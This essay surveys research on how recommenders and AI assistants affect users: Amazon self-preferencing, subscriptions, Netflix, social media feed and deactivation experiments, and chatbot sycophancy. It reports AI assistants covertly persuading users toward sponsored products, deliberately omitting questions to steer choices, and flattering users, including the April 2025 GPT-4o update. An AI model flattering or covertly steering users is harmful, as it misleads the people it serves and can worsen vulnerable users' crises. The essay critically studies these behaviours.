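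A high rank for Amazon's brands doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, because some people like them. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, tested this by hiding Amazon's brands from a group of shoppers. These shoppers mostly bought similar products instead. Using a model, the researchers estimated that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4%, about a tenth of it because other sellers would raise their prices. Moving the brands further down the search results brought customers no overall gain, since those who prefer them benefit from finding them quickly. (One of the three researchers joined Amazon in August 2025, after they had completed the work.)

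Farronato and colleagues found that people who could no longer see Amazon's brands didn't search any harder or shop more at other websites. If the estimate is right, a shop can lower its customers' benefit by around 5% without sending them elsewhere, and its retention figures wouldn't show the loss. Knowing about self-preferencing may not drive people away either. In a survey reported in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, consumers overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favours its own products, but few expected to buy less there as a result.

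### Sponsored advice from AI assistants

A customer can scroll past the adverts on a results page. An AI shopping assistant both chooses the products and describes them, so a sponsor's influence is harder to separate from advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured this influence in two experiments with 2,012 regular readers of e-books.

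Each participant chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked participants which books, if any, the service had promoted. The last column shows the average share of correct answers, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

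| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what it promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

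Putting sponsored books first had little effect, and most of the influence came from what the assistant wrote about them. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. But in the British headphone trial, 30% of people chose a product labelled "sponsored", while 38% chose one in the same positions when there were no labels. A label may put people off a product in a list, but have much less effect when an assistant gives them reasons to want it.

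It is harder to tell whether the persuasion did any harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. When the researchers offered participants a dollar for their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Judged by this choice, people who had been talked into a book valued it as much as people who had found their own.

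The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a persuasive assistant, compared with a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. Only about 35% had kept their book at first, so a fall of 5 points is roughly one in seven of them, though Salvi and colleagues call the change modest. Some of those who gave up their book may have been reacting to the manipulation rather than to the book.

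Participants who used an assistant were also more satisfied than those who used the search engine, although they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. Satisfaction scores would have given a company no reason to worry about the steering. The experiment ended after one choice, so it can't show whether people would have come back.

An assistant could also steer customers through the questions it asks. In a simulation, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) instructed an assistant not to ask about a feature on which the rival product was better, and the simulated customers ended up with worse choices. A milder commercial incentive had no effect. The customers' preferences were invented, so the paper draws no conclusions about real shoppers.

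Even honest advice can leave buyers worse off if the assistant compares the wrong products. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) found in a mathematical model that accurate rankings always increased consumer surplus when the assistant compared one set of products, but sometimes reduced it when the assistant compared another, because the rankings led people to buy things that were worth less to them.

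### Whether subscriptions align a company with its users

A streaming service that charges a monthly fee earns no margin on individual films and, if it carries no adverts, nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that revenue reflects value because members can easily cancel, and their argument is strongest for this kind of company.

The argument has some merit, but a subscription shows only that the service is worth at least its price to the subscriber. Suppose a service costs £10 a month and is worth £30 to one person, £11 to a second and £9 to a third. The first two subscribe, and their combined gain after paying is £21. The company then changes its recommendations, and the values become £15, £12 and £11. All three now subscribe, so income rises by half, but their combined gain falls to £8. The change made the service slightly better for the third person,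 who then subscribed, and much worse for the first, who would have subscribed either way.

People also have to notice that they are paying. If 1,000 subscribers no longer want a service, and each has a 10% chance of remembering to cancel in any month, about 280 will still be paying after a year. When a bank replaces someone's payment card, the subscription may lapse unless they enter the new details, so they have to decide whether they still want it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found that cancellations jumped when cards were replaced. They estimated that inattention raised the studied services' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%.

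Other customers remember their subscriptions but find them hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. The settlement doesn't show how many members stayed against their will, but a company can raise retention by making cancellation harder as well as by improving the service.

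A forgotten subscription is easy to spot because the customer pays without ever visiting. When members do watch, it is harder to tell whether they are paying for the recommendations or just for the catalogue. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* tries to separate the two, using 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix members, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. In its model, a title's appeal to a member depends on what they have watched before, and a recommendation adds a bonus. Netflix varies some of its recommendations at random in order to learn, and the paper uses this variation to estimate the bonus.

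The researchers checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, in eight groups of about a million members each. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing recommendations and calculated how each would change the chance that a member watches anything on a given day.

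| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in viewing | Change in concentration on few titles |
|---|---|---|
| A standard method from about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Members would thus still do most of their viewing even if recommendations were random, because they could search for titles or continue a series. The true losses would probably be larger, since the simulation assumes that people would keep trusting the recommendations as much as they do now. Even so, the result suggests that a member's decision to keep paying is weak evidence about how good the recommender is.

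Recommendations matter much more for a single title. Recommending a title to an average member roughly triples the chance that they watch it. The members who actually get the recommendation are even more likely to watch. The study attributes about 51% of the gap between them and an average member who doesn't see the recommendation to their being more likely to watch the title anyway, 42% to a recommendation having more effect on them than on other people, and only 7% to the effect it would have on anyone. Moderately popular titles gain the most from this targeting. The same model can estimate what a title adds to the catalogue by removing it and calculating how much viewing is lost after members switch to something else, but Netflix keeps those figures confidential.

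The researchers, most of them Netflix employees, can't tell how much of this viewing benefits members, because the bonus in their model combines two effects. A recommendation can increase viewing by telling someone about a film they will love, or by putting a film in front of them when they are too tired to look further.

### Regret at following a recommendation

Uğurel and Yabe compare recommended outings with what the user could have done instead. A bad suggestion of where to go costs time and petrol that nobody can refund. They define the *net utility* of an outing as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of getting there. A user's *regret* at following a recommendation is then

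regret = net utility of the best available option − net utility of the recommended one

For example, a celebrated restaurant across town might have a benefit of 9 and a travel cost of 5, for a net utility of 4. The user's usual café has a benefit of 6 and a travel cost of 1, for a net utility of 5. A noodle bar round the corner, which the user has never noticed, has a benefit of 7 and a travel cost of 1, for a net utility of 6. If the user goes to the restaurant, the regret is the noodle bar's net utility minus the restaurant's, or 6 − 4 = 2, even if the meal is excellent.

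Uğurel and Yabe describe regret as a comparison with what users would have found on their own, but their formula compares the recommendation with the best option of all. In this example, the user would have gone to the café, so following the recommendation left them worse off by 1, but the formula gives a regret of 2. The formula is stricter because it counts the recommender's failure to mention the noodle bar as a loss.

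Their rule is to recommend something only if the expected regret is below a set limit, and otherwise let users choose for themselves. They tested it on 250 simulated travellers in an artificial city, comparing each outing with the one the same traveller would have chosen without recommendations. A standard recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off and 43.8% better off. With the regret rule, 31.3% were worse off and 51.8% better off, although the system withheld recommendations 45% of the time. A much stricter limit helped less because it also removed useful suggestions. Even a recommender with perfect information about everyone's tastes left 27.8% worse off, partly because it did not account for traffic or what people would have done otherwise.

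The simulation can compare the two outings because it runs the same day twice, whereas a real company sees only the outing that happened.

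## Outside experiments on social media

To estimate how a feed or an app affects people, researchers can give a random group a different feed, or pay them to leave the app, and compare them with a similar group. Researchers independent of the platform can also ask questions whose answers companies seldom publish, such as whether users wish the app didn't exist.

### Re-ranking feeds from outside

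The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's posts only once. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) spent months changing the feeds people were actually using. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts Facebook, Reddit and X were about to show them on a desktop computer. The extension sent the text to the researchers' server, which returned a different order or selection. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so everyone had the same short delay. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election.

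The researchers tested five rankings. They chose the first two themselves and picked the others through a competition:

- *Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Bridging without hostility* did the same, but also moved down insults, scaremongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict common beliefs about Democrats and Republicans, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
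- *Approval from both sides* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- *Added news* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows each ranking's effect compared with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

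| Ranking | Hostility between parties | Quality of experiences online | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Bridging without hostility | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Approval from both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |

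To measure polarisation, Stray and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the combined index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which averaged about 40 points, fell by 1.5 points. The researchers compare this drop to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation, but it is significant only at the weaker 10% level.

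The new rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. People did report slightly worse experiences online, mainly in the two groups that saw added news or posts challenging stereotypes. The measure of online experiences covered whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, or seen something that affected them badly.

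The researchers report that time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32, or about 11%. Since outsiders increased time on X by reordering the posts, X's own ranking had not already maximised time spent on desktop computers. A company may therefore be able to make its feed less divisive without losing engagement.

These overall figures, however, are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, probably because the other three rankings started weeks later and the pooled analysis had few people in the control group to compare them with. A simple average of the five separate estimates shows an increase of only about 0.13 minutes on X. The extension also couldn't track phone use, so some of the extra time on X may have replaced time on the mobile app.

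The ranking that challenged stereotypes increased the time users spent on X, but users who saw it reported worse experiences across the three sites.

### Who stayed in the experiment

More than 255,000 people began the screening survey for this experiment. Of these, 16,823 installed the extension and completed the first full survey, 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week, and 3,739 finished the last survey in January 2025.

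The new rankings can't have caused people to drop out in the first week, because everyone saw their usual feed for at least the first 14 days. The researchers think many left because they were confused about when they would be paid. These dropouts don't bias the comparison between groups, but they make the sample less typical. The people who remained were willing to let strangers record and alter their feeds, did much of their browsing on a computer, and mostly leaned towards the Democrats.

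Later dropouts are more of a concern, because by then a new ranking could have driven people away. About 53% of those who kept the extension for a week completed at least one of the two later surveys, and this share was almost the same in the treatment and control groups. The relationship between staying and characteristics such as education, income and initial polarisation was also similar in both groups. The analysis also compares each person's answers with their earlier ones, which removes fixed differences between people.

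None of this rules out bias from people who dropped out because the experiment changed their attitudes. Suppose that, for every 97 people in the treatment group who answered, another three dropped out because their new feed had made them much more hostile to the other party. If their hostility rose by 0.9 standard deviations, including them would reduce the average effect to zero. There is no evidence that this happened, but an effect of 0.027 is small enough for a few such people to matter.

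The results for time are more reliable, because the extension kept recording people who ignored the surveys. On 10 January, 5,294 participants still had it installed.

### Separating habit from self-control

An experiment that changes a feed's ranking can show whether people use the feed more or less, but not whether they are happy with how much they use it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott and colleagues distinguish habits from self-control problems. A *habit* means that using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, while a *self-control problem* means that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who checks the football scores every morning may have a strong habit and no wish to change it.

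In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

The first was a three-week bonus that paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This shows only that people respond to money, so the researchers kept measuring after the payments stopped. The bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

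People used the apps less after the bonus ended, even though the apps were as useful as before. So some of the visits they would otherwise have made must have depended on earlier use. Habit is the obvious explanation, although some people may also have discovered during those three weeks that they preferred doing something else.

The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override it. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% of participants set ones strict enough to restrict their use. A person who always keeps to their plans would have no reason to do this, since a limit can only stop them from doing something they would otherwise choose to do. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access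 to the feature.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model to estimate how much use self-control problems cause in the long run. Spending less time on an app today weakens the habit, which makes it easier to spend less time tomorrow. Allowing for this raised the figure from 22 minutes to 48, or 31% of people's use of these apps. Allcott and colleagues still put the share at about a third in a 2026 policy summary.

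This estimate is the closest the experiments come to measuring the overrun in Kleinberg and colleagues' session model. It is cautious because it assumes that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, and some people probably set limits that were too generous. But it depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys also encouraged people to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, so a company that only offered the feature would probably see a smaller effect. The 31% applies to all six apps together, including web browsers, which people also use for work and shopping.

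The figure also counts any time beyond what people planned as a problem, which assumes that their plans reflect their interests better than their choices in the moment do. The surveys partly support this assumption. Both treatments made people less likely to report using their phones longer than they intended or losing sleep because of them. The bonus also improved concentration, but it had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

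Participants predicted their own behaviour surprisingly well. The control group underestimated its future use by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%, and the bonus group correctly predicted that they would use the apps less after the payments ended. But knowing about the habit had little effect on what they did. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began, which gave people a reason to cut down early, since a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for someone who takes full account of the habit. A user can therefore predict their use of an app fairly accurately and still use it more than they want to.

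### Users who would rather the app didn't exist

People with perfect self-control can also return to a service they wish would disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied how this happens on TikTok and Instagram (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024).

Economists usually measure the value of an app by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. This comparison includes any cost of being left out. For example, suppose a student would value her life in three situations as follows, with a life in which nobody has TikTok as the zero point:

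| Situation | Value to the student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$50 |

The usual measure compares the last two rows. Staying on TikTok is worth −10 − (−50) = $40 to her, so she would refuse $30 to leave. But compared with a world without TikTok, the app is worth −10 − 0 = −$10, so she would pay up to $10 to have it gone for everyone. Her choice to open TikTok every day is deliberate and well-informed, and each return benefits her, but only because she would otherwise be the one person not using it.

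To find out whether real users are in this position, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked users to consider deactivating an account for four weeks, and offered each a series of amounts to narrow down the lowest payment that person would accept.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them that a computer would generate an offer, and that a selected student whose lowest acceptable payment was below the offer would deactivate and receive the full amount. If a student needed $50 but said $80, they would miss a $20 gain at an offer of $70. If they said $20, they might have to deactivate for $30.

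The researchers asked each student for three valuations. In the first, only the student would leave. In the second, the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at the same university to deactivate in return for payment. In the third, the student chose whether all participating students, themselves included, would leave or nothing would change. The researchers would pay the other students what they required, so a student who chose for everyone to leave wouldn't be making classmates give up their accounts without compensation.

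| What the researchers measured among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that both apps are valuable by the usual measure, and that 92% of TikTok users would need to be paid to quit on their own. Yet most TikTok users would pay to have the app switched off for everyone. When students who didn't use TikTok are included, the average amount people would pay to remove it rises to $43. Asked why people still used an app they wished didn't exist, respondents most often cited the fear of missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information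 and addiction.

The second row of the table shows that users would still need $39 to leave TikTok after the others had been asked to go, even though they would pay for everyone to leave. These answers are compatible because the second question is about whether to stay on an emptier TikTok, while the third compares the present situation with no TikTok at all. Apparently many students would quite like to keep the app if fewer of their classmates used it. The researchers suggest that some people enjoy a product more when others are excluded.

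Students might also have wanted to switch off the apps because they dislike technology companies or think their classmates spend too long on their phones. To test this, the researchers asked another group the same questions about map apps, which should create much less social pressure. People valued maps less when they chose for everyone, but the value remained large and positive. General hostility to apps can't explain the results, but a dislike of social media in particular still could.

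Students may also have doubted that a whole campus would deactivate. The researchers promised to go ahead only if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more to remove the app, so disbelief probably made the estimates too small.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused may like the apps more. Among people who refused the Instagram study, 39% said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who were willing. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%. The question was hypothetical and no money was at stake, but the answers suggest that the trap also affects people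 who don't volunteer for such studies. About 70% of the users in the final sample were women, and all were college students, so the figure could be quite different for older users.

In a follow-up experiment, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared how much people valued other social apps if they left TikTok alone and if a proposed American ban removed everyone at once. People valued the other apps substantially more if everyone left. Someone who leaves alone may not find their friends on another app, so the alternatives look worse than they would if people could move together.

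Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a company can increase demand not only by improving its product but also by making life worse for non-users. For instance, it could restrict what people can see without an account. Such a change might bring more people back each day but leave all of them worse off than if the app had never existed.

### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also learn what an app does for people by having them stop using it and asking how they feel. For the largest experiment of this kind, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Paying both groups to deactivate made people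 less likely to change their answers simply because they were in a study about leaving the platform.

Meta staff took part in the research, so this was not a fully outside experiment. But the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

At the end, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Those who had been off Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group, and those who had been off Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Facebook effect would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. In a review of psychological treatments, the average treatment improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect.

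The magazine Reason (2025) objected to publicity for these results, pointing out that the Instagram effect was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The researchers had already reported this, giving a p-value of 0.016 before the correction and 0.14 after it. A study that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance, and this one tested 61, most of them political. Someone interested only in emotional state from the start has a reason to use the uncorrected figure, but the evidence for Instagram is clearly weaker than for Facebook.

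People in the Instagram group spent all the time they freed up on other phone apps, and people in the Facebook group spent most of theirs on them. The experiment therefore mainly compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps. The effects might have been quite different if people had spent the time with friends or asleep. Researchers have since tried the same method on AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

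These results seem to conflict with what people asked to be paid, since users wanted money to leave yet felt slightly better once they had left. They may have misjudged how they would feel, or kept using the apps out of habit. But they may also have missed things that questions about mood don't measure, such as news of a cousin's baby or a sale of second-hand bikes. A person can reasonably accept a little more anxiety to keep in touch, so a small improvement in mood doesn't prove that leaving was better for them overall.

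### What small effects can and can't rule out

Critics of the idea that social media has damaged teenagers' mental health often cite small effects like these. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that most of the experiments measure what happens when people who have used social media for years, usually adults, stop for one to three weeks. They can't show what would have happened if those people had never joined. For example, a teenager who has learned to compare herself with others may keep doing so after she deletes the app. Longer breaks might bring larger benefits, but the benefits might also fade as people get used to being away.

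Felton's main objection to these experiments is that one person leaves social media while everyone around them stays. Their friends still show them posts, arrange parties online and look at their phones over lunch. He compares this to one person giving up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, though he stresses that he isn't claiming the harms are similar. A better test would assign whole schools to leave or stay, but pupils at different schools know each other and many probably wouldn't comply.

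If only the student in the earlier example leaves TikTok, her position worsens from −$10 to −$50, and researchers running an experiment would conclude that TikTok is good for her. If everyone leaves, she gains $10. Small effects are therefore compatible with large collective harm, but this doesn't show that the harm exists. Felton accepts that other causes, such as economic troubles, may have contributed to the decline in teenagers' mental health. Experiments in which one person leaves are still the most relevant to someone deciding whether to delete their own account.

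A small average can also hide large differences between people. If one user in ten improved by 0.6 standard deviations after leaving Facebook and nobody else changed, the average improvement would be 0.06, about what the deactivation experiment found. In that experiment, the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they need confirmation.

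The people who value an app most are the least likely to appear in these averages. The deactivation experiment included only users who would leave for $25 a week, so it can't show how leaving would affect someone who runs a small business through Instagram or uses Facebook to talk to relatives abroad. Even among the students who agreed to take part in the study of collective traps, 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users would not pay to have the app removed, and some of them would lose a lot if it disappeared. Optional time limits avoid this problem because people who are happy with their use can ignore them, but a limit on one person's phone doesn't reduce their friends' use.

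## Chat assistants: a documented case and controlled experiments

A chat assistant writes its own answers instead of selecting other people's posts as a social media feed does, but it still acts as a recommender because it chooses one of many possible replies for a particular user. If two people ask whether they were right to skip a sister's wedding, an assistant might reassure one and suggest that the other apologise. The e-book experiments showed that sponsors can influence such answers. Users can too, because companies use their reactions to train an assistant and to choose which version to release.

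### How users' reactions shape an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers first train a model on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a system rates the answers using several *reward signals*, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

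As in X's ranking formula, the result depends on the weights. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café that has little chance of success. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signals and 0.5 on how much users will like it, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signals have a weight of 1 and liking has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer totals 0.90 and the flattering one 0.78. If liking also has a weight of 1, the flattering answer ranks first, with 1.5 to 1.3. The order changes when liking has a weight of 0.5, so a modest adjustment around that point can change how the assistant answers every user.

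Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and safety, and experienced staff try the model in what they call "vibe checks". The company then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the service.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that had done well in these A/B tests, then withdrew it within days. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about the events. They report that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. By April, the daily or weekly return rate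 of users had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

Engineers had made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, the default model, and tested the best few on users. Staff called the most successful one HH. OpenAI has since confirmed much of what happened, but some details come only from employees.

| | What OpenAI has said | What employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
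| A/B tests | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
| Objections | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | The team responsible for tone found HH too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations |
| Decision | The company launched because of the positive signals from users, which was "the wrong call" | Performance measures won out over the tone team's doubts |

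The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. People soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. That version, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman's comments suggest that it was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it partly to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

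OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later, more specific account, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

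If the employees are right about the return rate, HH brought people back more often despite a fault that OpenAI considered serious enough to withdraw it. This is evidence that a rise in returns doesn't prove a service is better. Flattery may not have caused the rise, since the update also included changes to memory and more recent information, which people may have found useful. It's also unclear whether most users were worse off. Those who complained loudly may not have been typical, and OpenAI's published accounts include neither a return rate nor a measure of whether returning users benefited.

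Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for all these cases, and the cases can't establish how often ChatGPT causes or worsens a crisis. They do show how serious the harm could be when an assistant agrees with someone who is losing touch with reality.

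### OpenAI's argument for watching returns

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) described how the company judges success. The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came for, and that "less time in the product" is often a good sign. But it also tracks how regularly people return, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

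Return visits are a better measure than session length. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from a longer conversation, and if the formula doesn't work, they can try a rival assistant next time. They have a recurring need, real alternatives and a way to judge the result, which are among the conditions that make a return good evidence of benefit. But someone who asks whether to confront their boss can tell at once whether the answer was comforting, and may never learn whether other advice would have served them better.

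People reportedly returned to HH more often too, which is a problem for OpenAI's claim. The company might reply that it never meant to rely on return visits alone, and its statement does mention work on measuring "real-world usefulness over the long term". It also argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe. That may be true, but people might also subscribe to an assistant that mainly reassures them.

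A company can measure its return rate accurately and still miss serious harm to a small group. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version brought all of them back the next day, when none would have returned otherwise. The overall return rate would rise by 0.07 percentage points. An A/B test would need millions of people in each group to detect such a small change, and the company would see it as an improvement.

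OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. In August it added reminders to take a break during long sessions and released GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

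Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He announced a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company spokesperson repeated the argument that return visits show that a product is useful. In December, Newsday reported a "code red" memo in which Altman called for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation.

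Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the loss of subscribers remained a challenge. Under such commercial pressure, staff who have to raise daily use by a set date have a reason to favour any version that does so, though the report doesn't show that OpenAI has gone back to rewarding flattery.

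### Whether flattery brings people back

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so isolating the effect of flattery takes an experiment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

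They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table compares the answers of people who got a flattering AI with those of the rest.

| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
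| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the response's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

A company that chose between the models by ratings and expected return visits would pick the flattering one, and its users would be less inclined to apologise. Participants couldn't easily protect themselves, because they were about equally likely to call either model objective or fair.

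However, Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other model in the second experiment to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The 13% therefore measures how much people prefer flattery to criticism, and a balanced adviser might have done better. The researchers also asked people whether they would use the model again, but didn't observe whether they did.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They asked 500 people to try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, then pick one to continue with. Participants chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely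 than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant twelve times. Those with the flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people, but felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. This resembles a fall in the value of the outside option in Kleinberg and colleagues' session model. A user might come back more often because friends have started to seem less rewarding, even if the assistant is no more helpful than before.

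The effect was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this comparison as exploratory. Flattery had no detectable effect on several of their main outcomes, such as whether people felt understood by others or recognised the limits of their own knowledge. The researchers also deliberately chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. There would probably be less room for flattery in everyday requests for recipes or help with code.

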